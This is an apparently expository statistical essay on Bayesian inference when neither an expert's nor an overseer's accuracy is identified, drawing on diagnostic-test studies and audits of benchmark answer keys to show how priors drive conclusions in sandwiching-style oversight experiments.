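Now suppose two analysts study the same items and have the same uniform prior for the overseer, from 50% to 100%. They differ only about the expert. The trusting analyst has a uniform prior for the expert's accuracy from 90% to 100%, and the skeptical analyst has one from 80% to 90%. With unlimited items and 80% agreement, they reach these conclusions about the overseer:

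| Overseer's accuracy | Trusting analyst | Skeptical analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Median before the data | 75% | 75% |
| Limiting range | 80% to 87.5% | 87.5% to 100% |
| Limiting median | 83.5% | 93.3% |
| Limiting 95% interval | 80.2% to 87.3% | 87.8% to 99.6% |
| Probability that it exceeds 90%, before the data | 20% | 20% |
| Probability that it exceeds 90%, in the limit | 0% | 78% |

With enough data, people with different priors converge on the same agreement rate, as these two analysts do. But their beliefs about the overseer, which are identical at the start, diverge once they see the data, because each uses a different belief about the expert to interpret the same 80%.

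A colleague who can't decide between them might give each prior a probability of one half and update on the data. The data slightly favor the skeptical prior, because a uniform prior on the overseer makes 80% agreement somewhat more likely when the expert is less accurate. The colleague's probability for the skeptical prior rises to 56% and stops there. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) examines the same behavior when an analyst is unsure whether an assumption that would identify the model is true. In some cases the probability of the assumption converges to a value strictly between zero and one, so no amount of data fully supports or refutes it.

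An analyst can get a narrow interval by assuming that the expert is never wrong. The overseer's accuracy is then identified, and with 40,000 items its 95% interval is about 79.6% to 80.4%. But if the expert is only 90% accurate, the overseer's true accuracy is 87.5%, and adding items narrows the interval around the wrong value. Gustafson considers this worse than a biased estimate with an interval wide enough to reflect the bias.

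His argument is persuasive when the prior is broad enough to include the truth. The trusting analyst allows for an imperfect expert but rules out any expert accuracy below 90%. If the expert is 85% accurate, the overseer is 92.9% accurate, and the trusting analyst's posterior will never include that figure.

### Learning about a quantity that is not identified

With uniform priors, the median for the expert's accuracy moves from 75% to 88.7%, and values below 80% become impossible. This change comes entirely from learning the agreement rate, which limits how inaccurate either judge can be. An analyst who plotted the prior against the posterior would see a large change and might wrongly conclude that the data had identified the expert's accuracy.

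Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, distinguish between what we can learn from the data about a parameter on its own and what we can learn about it once the identified part is known. If the prior links an unidentified parameter to the identified part, the data can shift that parameter's posterior, but its conditional posterior given the identified part is the same as its conditional prior. Gustafson observes that such a link is often unavoidable because the possible values of ψ depend on φ. In the running example, an expert accuracy of 70% is incompatible with 80% agreement under any prior.

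A small change between prior and posterior is also a poor guide to whether a parameter is identified. As *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022) points out, the two can overlap heavily even for an identified parameter, if the prior was informative and the data confirmed it. Suppose an analyst's prior for the expert's accuracy is Beta(180, 20), and the expert then gets 45 of 50 items with known answers right. The known answers identify the expert's accuracy, but the posterior is Beta(225, 25), which has the same mean as the prior and is only slightly narrower.

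Even when the data change the distribution of every named parameter, they leave the distribution of some other quantity unchanged. Poirier wrote in 1998 that there is "no Bayesian free lunch": a proper prior always makes it possible to analyze an unidentified model, but for some quantities the marginal prior and posterior are identical. In the running example, one such quantity is the probability that the overseer is more accurate than the expert. It is 50% under the uniform priors and remains exactly 50% after any number of items, because swapping the two accuracies changes neither the prior nor the likelihood.

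A more detailed version is the expert's share of the judges' combined shortfall from perfection:

share = ln(2e − 1) / [ln(2e − 1) + ln(2o − 1)]

The expert's share of the combined shortfall is 0 if the expert is perfect and the overseer makes all the errors, and 1 if the overseer is perfect and the expert makes them all. Under the uniform priors, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely whatever the agreement rate, so the share's posterior always equals its prior. The data determine the size of the combined shortfall but provide no information about how to divide it.

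### Convergence of the sampler

For most latent class models, software can't compute the posterior exactly, so it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method takes a long random walk through the possible parameter values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The sampler has converged when its draws represent the posterior well. One way to check this is to compare several walks with different starting points.

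Whether the sampler has converged is unrelated to whether the posterior is narrow. With 400 items, running the sampler ten times longer estimates the same 21-point interval more precisely. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, report the view of Kass and colleagues that a lack of identification is no problem for these samplers, provided the posterior is proper and the analyst has ruled out a programming error as the cause.

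Gustafson reports that standard samplers tend to perform worse on unidentified models as the sample grows. The running example suggests why. The probable pairs of accuracies lie along a curved ridge, which is about as long with 40,000 items as with 400 but only a tenth as thick. A sampler that moves by small random steps must take steps about a tenth as long to stay on the ridge, so it needs roughly a hundred times as many to travel from one end to the other. If the analyst stops too early, the sampler may have explored only part of the ridge, and the computed interval will be narrower than the true posterior interval. The analyst could easily mistake this for an effect of having more items.

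Florens and Simoni reach a more favorable conclusion for a different class of models, in which samplers move more freely when the analyst omits the restrictions that would identify the parameters. A sampler's behavior is therefore poor evidence of whether the parameters are identified. In Gelman's *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference* (2014), his colleague Ben Goodrich similarly warns that bad starting values, too few iterations or an awkward prior can make a sampler fail even when the likelihood has a unique maximum.

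### What a proper posterior guarantees

In 1971 the statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in passing that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". San Martín and González call the sentence famous, and researchers who assess medical tests still rely on it. *Modeling Without a Gold Standard* (Louzada, Pereira and colleagues, 2014) cites Lindley for the claim that a Bayesian model is always valid, even if it is not identifiable, because the analyst can combine the identifiable parameters with prior information.

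A posterior is proper if its total probability is finite, so that it can be rescaled to one. A proper prior ensures this in models like these, so Lindley was right that the calculation works. But a posterior can be proper even if the data had little influence on it. In Gelman's example, a probability has a Beta(2, 2) prior and the data carry no information about it, so the posterior is also Beta(2, 2).

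Joseph Kadane pointed out in the 1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same for Bayesian and classical statisticians. A prior can add a belief about the expert where the data provide no information, but it doesn't change which pairs of accuracies the data can distinguish.

Improper priors, whose total probability is infinite, can remove even Lindley's guarantee. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that when a model splits into an identified and an unidentified part, the joint posterior is proper if and only if both the posterior of the identified part and the conditional prior of the unidentified part are proper. An analyst might break this condition by accident by choosing a flat prior on the log-odds of the expert's accuracy, ln(e/(1 − e)), to appear neutral. The log-odds grow without limit as the expert approaches perfection, and the likelihood doesn't fall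 to compensate, because a perfect expert fits 80% agreement as well as any other. The likelihood times the prior therefore integrates to infinity at every sample size, and no posterior exists.

### When updating helps and when it harms

Some uncertainty never goes away, so using the data may not improve on the prior estimate. Neath and Samaniego (1997), in *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models*, find that in a binomial model with two parameters, the posterior estimate of an unidentified parameter can be worse than the prior estimate, even as the sample size goes to infinity.

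In the running example, the data can move the estimate further from the truth. With uniform priors, the analyst's estimate of the overseer's accuracy is 75% before the data, and the posterior mean converges to 89.2%. If the expert is in fact perfect, the overseer's true accuracy is 80%, so the estimate goes from five points away from the truth to about nine. The data make the estimate worse whenever the overseer's true accuracy is below about 82.1%, which at this agreement rate means the expert is more than about 96.8% accurate.

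For the rest of the region, from 82.1% to 100%, the posterior mean is closer to the truth than the prior mean. Updating also helps on average if the analyst's prior fairly describes the experts and overseers who might turn up. If both accuracies were drawn from the uniform priors, the root-mean-square error of the estimate would fall from 14.4 percentage points without data to 10.7 with unlimited data. Updating never increases the expected squared error when it is averaged over the prior in this way. Neath and Samaniego instead look for the priors that lead to better estimates given the experiment's actual information. They conclude that updating tends to help in their model, but this doesn't automatically extend to every latent class model.

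Gustafson likewise argues for judging each model separately. One of his examples is a model for estimating the effect of an exposure on a disease when an important cause is unobserved. It has seven unknowns and only six free frequencies, yet in the cases he examined, the limiting 95% interval for the effect was at most 0.05 wide on the scale of log odds ratios, which is negligible in practice. He used the simulation method described above, so the exact figure is again uncertain, but the general point is sound. If the expert and the overseer had agreed on 98% of the items instead of 80%, and their errors were independent, the region for the overseer's accuracy would run only from 98% to 100%. The overseer's accuracy would still not be identified, but few decisions would depend on its exact value within that range.

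## Whether the posterior's shape inside the region can be trusted

In the running example, the data limit the overseer's accuracy to between 80% and 100%, and the limiting posterior makes some values in that region more probable than others. Statisticians disagree about how useful these relative probabilities are. Non-Bayesian methods estimate the region but, as Gustafson (2010) notes in *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models*, do not rank the values inside it by plausibility.

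Liao and Jiang (2010), in *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*, argue for using the whole posterior because an analyst can recover the region from it, but not the reverse. In one of their simulations, an unobserved mean lay between two measured means, 0 and 5. With a flat prior, the posterior density was high across the whole range. With a normal prior centered on 0, most of the posterior fell between 0 and 2. Liao and Jiang accept that this second posterior makes the region look smaller than it is, but they value the information it adds about where the true mean lies. They recommend a flat prior for estimating the region and an informative prior for estimating the parameter itself.

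A mean of 1 and a mean of 4 fit the simulated data equally well, so the second posterior is more informative only if the prior correctly favored values near 0.

Flat priors have the same problem. Liao and Jiang observe that a flat prior on several unknowns can still give a posterior for one of them that is not flat. In the running example, uniform priors on both accuracies similarly made an overseer accuracy of 80% about 1.7 times as probable as one of 100%, which few analysts who choose uniform priors intend.

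### Two shapes that fit equally well

*Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* proves that the data can't settle such disagreements. Suppose two researchers use the same likelihood and the same prior for the identified part, but different conditional priors for the rest. They then give the same probability to every possible dataset, so no result can favor one over the other.

In the running example, uniform priors on the two accuracies make every value of the expert's share of the combined shortfall equally likely. A second analyst might have the same expectations about agreement but think the expert probably makes fewer of the errors, with a Beta(1, 3) prior on that share and hence a mean of 25%. With unlimited items and 80% agreement, they conclude:

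| | Uniform prior on the share | Beta(1, 3) prior on the share |
|---|---|---|
| Median for the expert's accuracy | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| Median for the overseer's accuracy | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| 80% interval for the overseer's accuracy | 81.6% to 97.5% | 80.5% to 89.4% |

Unlike the priors of the trusting and skeptical analysts, these priors imply the same expectations about the agreement rate, so a colleague who began by giving each a probability of one half would still do so after any number of items.

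### How the data can change the shape

Gustafson shows that in some models, two datasets can give the same region but different posteriors inside it. In those models, the data can influence the posterior's shape, so reporting the shape can add information beyond the region and the prior.

His first example is a medical trial with imperfect compliance. Researchers randomly assign people to treatment or control, but some never take the treatment and others always take it, whatever their assignment. The target is the treatment's average effect on everyone. The trial provides no data on how the never-takers would have fared with treatment or the always-takers without it. Because the outcome is yes or no, each unknown average lies between 0 and 1, and the region for the effect is as wide as the share of people who ignore their assignment.

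Suppose that 40% of people ignore their treatment assignment and the region runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If 35% never take the treatment and 5% always do, the limiting posterior puts 57% of its probability within 0.1 of the center. If the split is 25% and 15%, it puts 73% there. The second posterior is more peaked because the two unknown averages have more similar weights and so offset each other more often. The trial reveals the split, so the data influence the shape. But the shape also depends on Gustafson's prior, which makes the two averages uniform and independent, and the trial can't check either assumption.

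The running example has too few unknowns for the posterior's shape to change while the region stays fixed, since the agreement rate alone determines both. The full latent class model for one expert and one overseer does allow this, because its three free frequencies can vary while the endpoints of the region for, say, the overseer's sensitivity stay the same.

### What the shape is worth on average

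To measure the benefit, Gustafson treats each distribution as a forecast of the true value. He scores it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the density it gives to the truth, so a forecast that puts more density there loses less. The Bayes risk is the average loss when the true parameters vary according to a prior. He compares four forecasts, all for an unlimited sample:

- the full limiting posterior, which uses everything that the data identify
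- a region-only posterior, which uses the full prior but learns nothing from the data except the endpoints of the region
- the prior for the target, truncated to the region
- a uniform density over the region.

In the second example, researchers want to know how much an environmental exposure raises the risk of a disease among people with a certain genotype, but their data include only genotype and disease. They assume that exposure is unrelated to genotype, that the gene does not affect disease risk in unexposed people, and that they know how common exposure is. Gustafson gives each of the three unknown disease risks a Beta(2, 2) prior, which mildly favors values near 50%.

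He estimated the Bayes risks from 10,000 simulated truths per example. The percentages below express each difference as the extra density the better forecast typically gives to the true value.

| Reduction in Bayes risk | Compliance trial | Gene and exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior compared with region-only posterior | 0.0235 (2.4%) | 0.0029 (0.3%) |
| Region-only posterior compared with truncated prior | 0.141 (15%) | 0.154 (17%) |
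| Region-only posterior compared with uniform density | 0.088 (9%) | 0.189 (21%) |

The first row shows that the data add little value beyond determining the region. Gustafson calls this added value negligible in practice for the second example. Nearly all the benefit comes from combining the region with the full prior instead of a cruder substitute.

That benefit is also an average over the same prior that was used to compute the posterior. Gustafson acknowledges that if the simulated truths come from a given prior, an analyst who uses that prior is bound to do best. In the gene example, the shape adds nothing if the three disease risks have uniform priors instead of Beta(2, 2), because the limiting posterior is then flat across the region.

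He also tested the case where the true values come from a different prior than the analyst's. In the compliance trial he varied the distribution of never-takers, always-takers and compliers, and the posterior still did better than the uniform density even when the two priors were far apart. He reads this as considerable robustness. But the trial identifies those three proportions, so an analyst with unlimited data would correct any mistake about them. The two averages that the trial can't identify had uniform distributions under both priors. The limiting posterior was therefore still correct, and on average it could not have done worse than the uniform density.

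A harder test is to change the part of the prior that the data never revise. In the running example at 80% agreement, if the uniform priors are right, the limiting posterior's density at the overseer's true accuracy is typically only about 1% higher than that of a flat distribution from 80% to 100%. If the overseer is usually the better judge, with an average of 25% of the combined shortfall, the posterior's density there is about 11% lower than the flat distribution's. If the expert is usually the better judge and the overseer's share averages 75%, it is about 15% higher. The value of the shape therefore depends mainly on which judge tends to be better, which is often what the researchers want to find out.

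### How often the intervals contain the truth

Analysts usually summarize a posterior with a credible interval, a range that contains the target with a stated posterior probability. In *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, Gustafson (2011) examines when these intervals contain the true value.

Averaged over the prior, the posterior's credible intervals contain the truth at exactly their stated rate. If the expert's and the overseer's accuracies varied across a long series of experiments according to the analyst's prior, the analyst's 80% intervals would contain the truth in 80% of those experiments. This holds for any number of items, whether or not the model is identified.

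A single experiment has one expert, whose accuracy is fixed. In an identified model with plenty of data, an 80% credible interval would contain that accuracy in about 80% of repeated samples. This proportion is the interval's coverage. In a partially identified model, the interval converges to a fixed range as items are added, so coverage tends to 1 if the true accuracy is inside that range and to 0 if it is outside. The only exception is a true accuracy exactly at an endpoint of the range, because sampling error keeps moving the interval's endpoint to either side of it.

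With uniform priors and 80% agreement, the 80% interval for the expert's accuracy approaches 81.6% to 97.5% as the sample grows. If the expert's true accuracy is 98%, the interval contains it in roughly 20% of samples of 100 items, 5% of samples of 400 and less than 0.1% of samples of 1,600, and eventually always misses it. The overseer's true accuracy is then 81.25%, which the overseer's interval also eventually misses because it approaches the same limits.

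Both intervals miss the true accuracies whenever one judge accounts for less than 10% of the combined shortfall. This is a problem for sandwiching experiments, which rely on an expert who is much more accurate than the overseer. The larger the gap between them, the more likely intervals based on uniform priors are to miss both accuracies.

The failures don't depend on the expert's accuracy alone. If the same 98% accurate expert agreed with a better overseer on 90% of the items, the limiting 80% interval for the expert would run from 90.9% to 98.9%, which contains the true value. Gustafson found the same pattern in the compliance trial. Intervals failed only when the two unknown averages were extreme in opposite directions, but which extremes led to failure depended on the ratio of always-takers to never-takers.

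He also proves that a surprising value of an identified quantity does not make failure more likely. If all the combinations of accuracies that produce a given agreement rate are weighted by the prior, the limiting 80% interval misses exactly 20% of that weight, whether the analyst expected that rate or thought it very unlikely. Enough data can therefore correct a bad misjudgment of the agreement rate, but not a misjudgment of how the errors divide between the judges.

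Another of Gustafson's examples corresponds to estimating prevalence from a single expert with unknown sensitivity and specificity, and no overseer. One version uses a uniform prior over sensitivities above 70% and specificities above 90%. If the expert flags 25% of the items, the prevalence can be anywhere from 16.7% to 35.7%. Gustafson simulated five cases with true prevalences from 28.6% to 34.3%, in which the expert's sensitivity moved steadily toward its lower limit and the specificity toward 100%. As the sample size increased, up to 20,000, coverage of the 90% interval rose toward 1 in the three milder cases and fell toward 0 in the other two, where the prevalence was 32.9% and 34.3%. The fall was slow, so a simulation with a few hundred items could suggest that an interval is reliable even though it would fail in a larger study.

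### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

A frequentist confidence interval must reach its stated coverage whatever the true value is. A highest-density credible set collects the most plausible values until their combined probability reaches the stated level. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that in large samples, this credible set leaves out part of the estimated region. Frequentist confidence sets extend beyond the region's boundaries to allow for sampling error.

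In the running example, the upper end of the region for the overseer's accuracy is always 100%, so a confidence interval only has to allow for error at the lower end. With an observed agreement of 80%, the 95% intervals are:

| Items | Credible interval, uniform priors | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 79% to 99% | 76.7% to 100% |
| 40,000 | 80% to 99% | 79.7% to 100% |
| Unlimited | 80.4% to 99.4% | 80% to 100% |

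These credible intervals leave 2.5% of the probability on each side. The limiting highest-density interval runs from 80% to 98.7%, because the density is lowest near 100%. The choice between the two matters if the expert is perfect, because the overseer's accuracy is then exactly 80%, which is in the highest-density interval but just outside the one in the table.

Bayesian and frequentist methods disagree about values inside the region, but much less about the region itself. According to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012), a credible set for the true parameter can be strictly smaller than the frequentist confidence set, but in large samples the two approaches give corresponding answers if the target is the region. With 400 items, a Bayesian who wanted an interval with a 95% probability of containing the whole region would also report about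 76.7% to 100%.

The confidence interval keeps its guarantee by using only the information about the experts that the verdicts contain, which is a drawback if other information exists. A team that knows from other work that its expert is about 90% accurate could not use that knowledge and would still report that the overseer could be perfect. Moon and Schorfheide's compromise is to report the estimated region and information about the conditional prior next to any credible set, so that readers can see how much of the narrowing comes from each.

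### Evidence about these experts

An 80% interval is right 80% of the time only across the population of experiments that the prior describes. A prior based on how often comparable experts err on comparable items describes a real population, at least roughly. A uniform prior from 50% to 100% usually doesn't, since few research teams would hire a specialist who was as likely to be 55% accurate as 95%. The posterior's shape inside the region therefore deserves weight when the prior is based on comparable experts' error rates. When the prior is uniform only for convenience, the finding is the region itself, because the shape inside it depends on that choice.

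The evidence can come from outside the experiment, and it need not identify the parameter by itself. In another of Liao and Jiang's simulations, the prior represented estimates from an earlier study, and the posterior concentrated in the corner of the region closest to those estimates. Jiang also notes that, in large samples, an analyst can approximate the posterior by combining an estimated region with a prior from a different study.

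Suppose the expert in the running example had also judged 50 comparable items with known answers and got 45 right. Starting from a flat prior, this gives a Beta(46, 6) prior for the expert's accuracy. If the prior for the overseer stays uniform, the limiting 80% interval for the overseer's accuracy narrows from 81.6%–97.5% to 84.5%–95.2%, while the median stays at about 88.7%. The matching interval for the expert is 83.2%–93.5%, so it too excludes an accuracy of 98%. The data now support that exclusion, because an expert who is right 98% of the time would get five or more of 50 items wrong only about once in 300 attempts.

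## Where priors on expert accuracy come from and how much they decide

Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) based the priors in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* largely on what specialists told them, and later work on imperfect tests still builds on that paper.

### Turning a panel's opinion into a prior

They used the survey of 162 Cambodian refugees described earlier. Of these, 38 tested positive for Strongyloides on both the stool examination and the blood test, 87 on the blood test only, 2 on the stool examination only, and 35 on neither. A stool examination is positive only if someone sees the parasite under a microscope, so it misses many infections. The blood test can react to something other than Strongyloides or to a past infection.

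Joseph and colleagues reviewed the literature and consulted a panel from the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases. For each test's sensitivity and specificity they settled on a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. They then chose the Beta distribution whose mean is the center of the range and whose standard deviation is a quarter of its width. For a mean m and a standard deviation s, the two Beta coefficients add up to

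a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

The range for the sensitivity of the stool examination was 5% to 45%, so the mean m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is 0.10. The two Beta parameters therefore sum to 17.75, which gives Beta(4.44, 13.31).

| Unknown | Range from the panel | Prior | Imagined patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stool sensitivity | 5% to 45% | Beta(4.44, 13.31) | 18 |
| Stool specificity | 90% to 100% | Beta(71.25, 3.75) | 75 |
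| Blood test sensitivity | 65% to 95% | Beta(21.96, 5.49) | 27 |
| Blood test specificity | 35% to 100% | Beta(4.1, 1.76) | 6 |

For the prevalence, about which they knew very little, they used a uniform prior.

As the last column shows, a ten-point prior range near 95% counts as much as having tested 75 uninfected people. The survey probably included only about 39, so the prior would outweigh the data on stool specificity even if we knew which refugees were infected. Similarly, a panel that expects a proof checker to catch between 60% and 90% of flawed proofs has added the equivalent of testing the checker on 32 proofs known to be flawed, probably without realizing it.

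### The sampler

Joseph and colleagues computed the posterior with a Gibbs sampler, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that updates the unknowns in turn. The sampler alternates between drawing possible infection statuses for the people tested and re-estimating the tests' accuracy as if those statuses were true.

Suppose the current values are a prevalence of 76%, a sensitivity of 31% and specificity of 96% for the stool examination, and 89% and 67% for the blood test. Someone who is positive only on the blood test is then infected with probability

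(0.76 × 0.69 × 0.89) / (0.76 × 0.69 × 0.89 + 0.24 × 0.96 × 0.33) = 0.86

The sampler uses this probability to draw the number of infected people among the 87, and does the same for the other three groups. If the draws are 75 for this group, 37 for people positive on both tests, 2 for stool only and 10 for neither, then 124 people are infected, and the stool examination detected 39 of them and missed 85. The sampler adds these counts to the priors and draws a new prevalence from Beta(125, 39) and a new stool sensitivity from Beta(43.44, 98.31). It updates the other three unknowns in the same way, then repeats the cycle with the new values. Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 cycles and based their estimates on the last 20,000.

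The priors influence the sampler's guesses about who is infected, and the next step uses those guesses as if they were observations. The sampler never compares them with anyone's actual infection status.

### What the data changed

| Unknown | 95% interval before the data | 95% interval after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3% to 98% | 52% to 91% |
| Stool sensitivity | 7% to 47% | 22% to 44% |
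| Stool specificity | 89% to 99% | 91% to 99% |
| Blood test sensitivity | 63% to 92% | 80% to 95% |
| Blood test specificity | 31% to 96% | 36% to 95% |

The interval for stool sensitivity shrank by almost half, while the one for the blood test's specificity hardly changed. Joseph and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of uninfected refugees. But if they had known which 39 people were uninfected, that interval would have been about 27 points wide instead of 59, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing who was infected.

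Joseph and colleagues also tried other priors. Widening every range by ten percentage points changed the interval for the prevalence from 52%–91% to 41%–91%, and narrowing every range by the same amount changed it to 58%–94%. The wider priors moved only the lower end. They explain that a specificity can't exceed 100%, so widening a range that already reaches 100% also lowers its mean. A lower specificity implies that more of the positive results are false, which lowers the estimated number of infections.

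Treating the test's accuracy as known when it wasn't had a larger effect. With the elicited priors, the blood test alone gave an interval for prevalence of 23% to 99%. Fixing its sensitivity at exactly 80% and its specificity at exactly 70% changed the interval to 78% to 99%. Both values are close to the prior medians, so the 55-point reduction in width comes almost entirely from treating them as certain.

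### Precision that no sample size can reach

Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Studies*, used the posteriors from the refugee survey as priors for a second survey and asked how many people the second survey would need. Even with unlimited people, the 95% interval for the prevalence would be 26 percentage points wide on average with the blood test alone and 20 points wide with both tests. Reaching an average of 20 points with both tests would take 32,809 people, compared with about 70 with a perfect test.

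Another of their examples is closer to an oversight experiment, because the aim is to score a new test against an imperfect reference, a culture test for chlamydia. An earlier study of 3,639 men had estimated the culture test's sensitivity at about 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and its specificity at 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Few oversight teams will ever know their experts' accuracy this precisely. Dendukuri and colleagues used uniform priors for the prevalence and for the new test, and calculated how many men researchers would need for intervals 20 points wide to have an average posterior probability of 95%.

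| Assumption about culture | Men needed for the new test's sensitivity | Men needed for its specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 308 | 308 |
| Imperfect, with the priors above | 492 | No number is enough |

They counted anything above 100,000 as infinite. Knowing the reference to within a few points was enough to measure one kind of error in the new test, but not the other.

### Which error rate of the expert matters

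The reason is a pair of exact relations that follow from the four pair probabilities under conditional independence. As before, the subscript 1 is for the overseer and 2 for the expert:

1 − Sp₁ = [Se₂ · P(only overseer flags) − (1 − Se₂) · P(both flag)] / [Se₂ − P(expert flags)]

Se₁ = [Sp₂ · P(both flag) − (1 − Sp₂) · P(only overseer flags)] / [P(expert flags) − (1 − Sp₂)]

The estimate of the overseer's specificity depends on the expert's sensitivity, because if the expert misses many flaws, the flags the expert didn't confirm may well be correct. The estimate of the overseer's sensitivity depends on the expert's specificity, because an overseer who ignored the expert's false alarms may have missed nothing.

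Take the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, where both judges flag 80, only the overseer flags 160 and only the expert flags 20:

| Assumption about the expert | Result for the overseer |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity 100% | Specificity 82.2% |
| Sensitivity 80% | Specificity 84.0% |
| Sensitivity 50% | Specificity 90.0% |
| Sensitivity 40% | Specificity 94.7% |
| Specificity 100% | Sensitivity 80.0% |
| Specificity 99% | Sensitivity 86.2% |
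| Specificity 98% | Sensitivity 94.0% |

Changing the expert's assumed specificity by one percentage point changes the estimate of the overseer's sensitivity by six to eight points. The expert flags only 100 outputs, so a false alarm rate of 1% would make eight or nine of those flags wrong. When flaws are rare, a prior on the expert's specificity has to be very precise to be useful.

The same relations explain the refugee results. The counts imply that the blood test's specificity is 93% if the stool examination detects 31% of infections, and 52% if it detects 40%. The posterior for stool sensitivity covers both 31% and 40%, so the data could only slightly narrow the range for the blood test's specificity.

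Inao, Okada and colleagues at Hokkaido University found the pattern in *Simulation studies on the estimation of sensitivity and specificity* (2023). They repeatedly simulated data for 2,000 people and two independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, and gave the priors the weight of 5 to 500 imagined patients. When only the first test's sensitivity had an informative prior, centered on the true value, the estimate of the second test's sensitivity had a constant bias. Neither strengthening the prior nor fixing the first test's sensitivity at exactly 70% reduced this bias. The same happened with specificity.

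By the formulas above, if prevalence is 10% and the first test's sensitivity is fixed at 70%, the second test's sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 100%. The uniform priors on the other unknowns then determine where in that range the estimate falls. An informative prior on the first test's specificity reduced the bias in the estimate of the second test's sensitivity, as expected from the formulas. Some bias remained when infections were very rare. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the simulated samples contained only about ten infected people, which is too few for any of these methods.

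Inao and colleagues recommend informative priors for both tests, though they doubt how far their result generalizes. For an oversight experiment this advice is awkward, because the second test is the overseer, whose accuracy the experiment is supposed to measure. An analyst can instead gather evidence on both the expert's sensitivity and the expert's specificity. This satisfies the rule of thumb from Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, that with one or two tests at least two unknowns need substantive priors. (A third independent test would remove the need.)

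All of this assumes independent errors. When Dendukuri and Joseph added the two covariances to the refugee model, they needed informative priors on at least four unknowns instead of two. They had no information about the covariances, so they made every feasible positive value equally likely. The prevalence interval became 54% to 99%. Fixing both covariances at zero gave a median prevalence of 77%, and fixing them at their largest possible values gave 91%.

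The specialists also disagreed with one another about the blood test's specificity. With a pessimist's range of 35% to 70%, the estimated prevalence was between 53% and 99%. With an optimist's range of 70% to 100%, it was between 76% and 99%. A prevalence of 60% was therefore plausible under the pessimist's range but not under the optimist's.

### Evidence about experts

A panel can give ranges for an expert's error rates as easily as for a blood test's, but its members usually come from the expert's field and may share the expert's blind spots. Some record of the expert's performance is a better basis for the prior.

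**Items with known answers** give the most direct evidence. A team can insert known flaws into some outputs and count how many the expert catches. Suppose the expert in the 1,000-output example catches 5 of 10 inserted flaws. Starting from a flat prior, the expert's sensitivity is between 23% and 77% with 95% probability. The verdict counts rule out sensitivities below 33%, but the rest of that range allows an overseer specificity from 84% to 100%. If the expert catches 50 of 100, the range for overseer specificity narrows to 87% to 94%.

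These ranges are valid only if the inserted flaws are as hard to find as the natural ones, and I expect they are often easier, since somebody had to think of them. Errors in the answer key can also make an expert look less accurate. If the expert and the key are each right on 95% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 90.5% of the items.

Agreement between experts is poor support for a prior that their accuracy is high, because experts who make the same mistakes also agree. An analyst who sets the prior using the agreement between two experts and then includes the same pairs of labels in the likelihood counts the same evidence twice.

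**Adjudication**, in which a further expert settles doubtful labels, relies on another judge with an unknown error rate, so the adjudicated labels can't be treated as the truth. If an expert is right 90% of the time and an independent adjudicator 95%, the adjudicator will overturn 14% of the labels, which overstates the expert's error rate of 10%. An adjudicator who reads the expert's reasoning first may accept some of the expert's mistakes, which lowers the estimated error rate.

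One emergency physician reviewed the reference answers in *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, and rated 44% of them fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. We don't know how often a second physician would have agreed. The percentages are based on 241 reviews of 120 questions, so a prior that counted each review as a separate item would be about twice as strong as the evidence justifies.

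Many teams save money by adjudicating only the items on which two experts disagree. Even a perfect adjudicator would then never see the items that both experts got wrong. If two experts disagree on 18% of items, the adjudicator would find one wrong label in each disputed pair and conclude that the experts err 9% of the time, which is the lowest error rate the data allow.

### What audits of reference answers found

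Audits of published reference answers give some idea of how far wrong a confident prior can be. The errors look manageable for older, easier material. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten standard test sets. It also cites an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed at most 3.1% of the items in any benchmark.

Error rates appear much higher on harder material. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level and other very difficult mathematics. *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* (Miller, 2026) reports that more than 60 contributed. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably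 valid. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the June update, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

The 42% figure counts faulty items, and Epoch AI's totals don't show how many of those had wrong answers. In a discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the person who wrote one public problem conceded that its statement had contained a nonsensical formula, but reported hearing that models still found approximately correct answers. A latent class model allows for wrong labels but can't represent an item whose question makes no sense, because such an item has no true class.

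If even half of the problems that Epoch AI changed had a wrong answer, the accuracy of the reference answers was about 79%. Before the review, a prior of Beta(180, 20) for this accuracy would have seemed reasonable, since specialists had written and checked the problems. That prior puts 95% of its probability between 85% and 94%, and almost none at 79% or below.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, another very difficult benchmark, and judged each item's question, final answer and explanation separately. They found 668 items sound as released and revised 1,143, with two independent teams making repairs and their own experts making the final decision. They could not settle the remaining 689. Among the items that failed the initial check, most questions were well formed but only about half of the answers were clearly valid.

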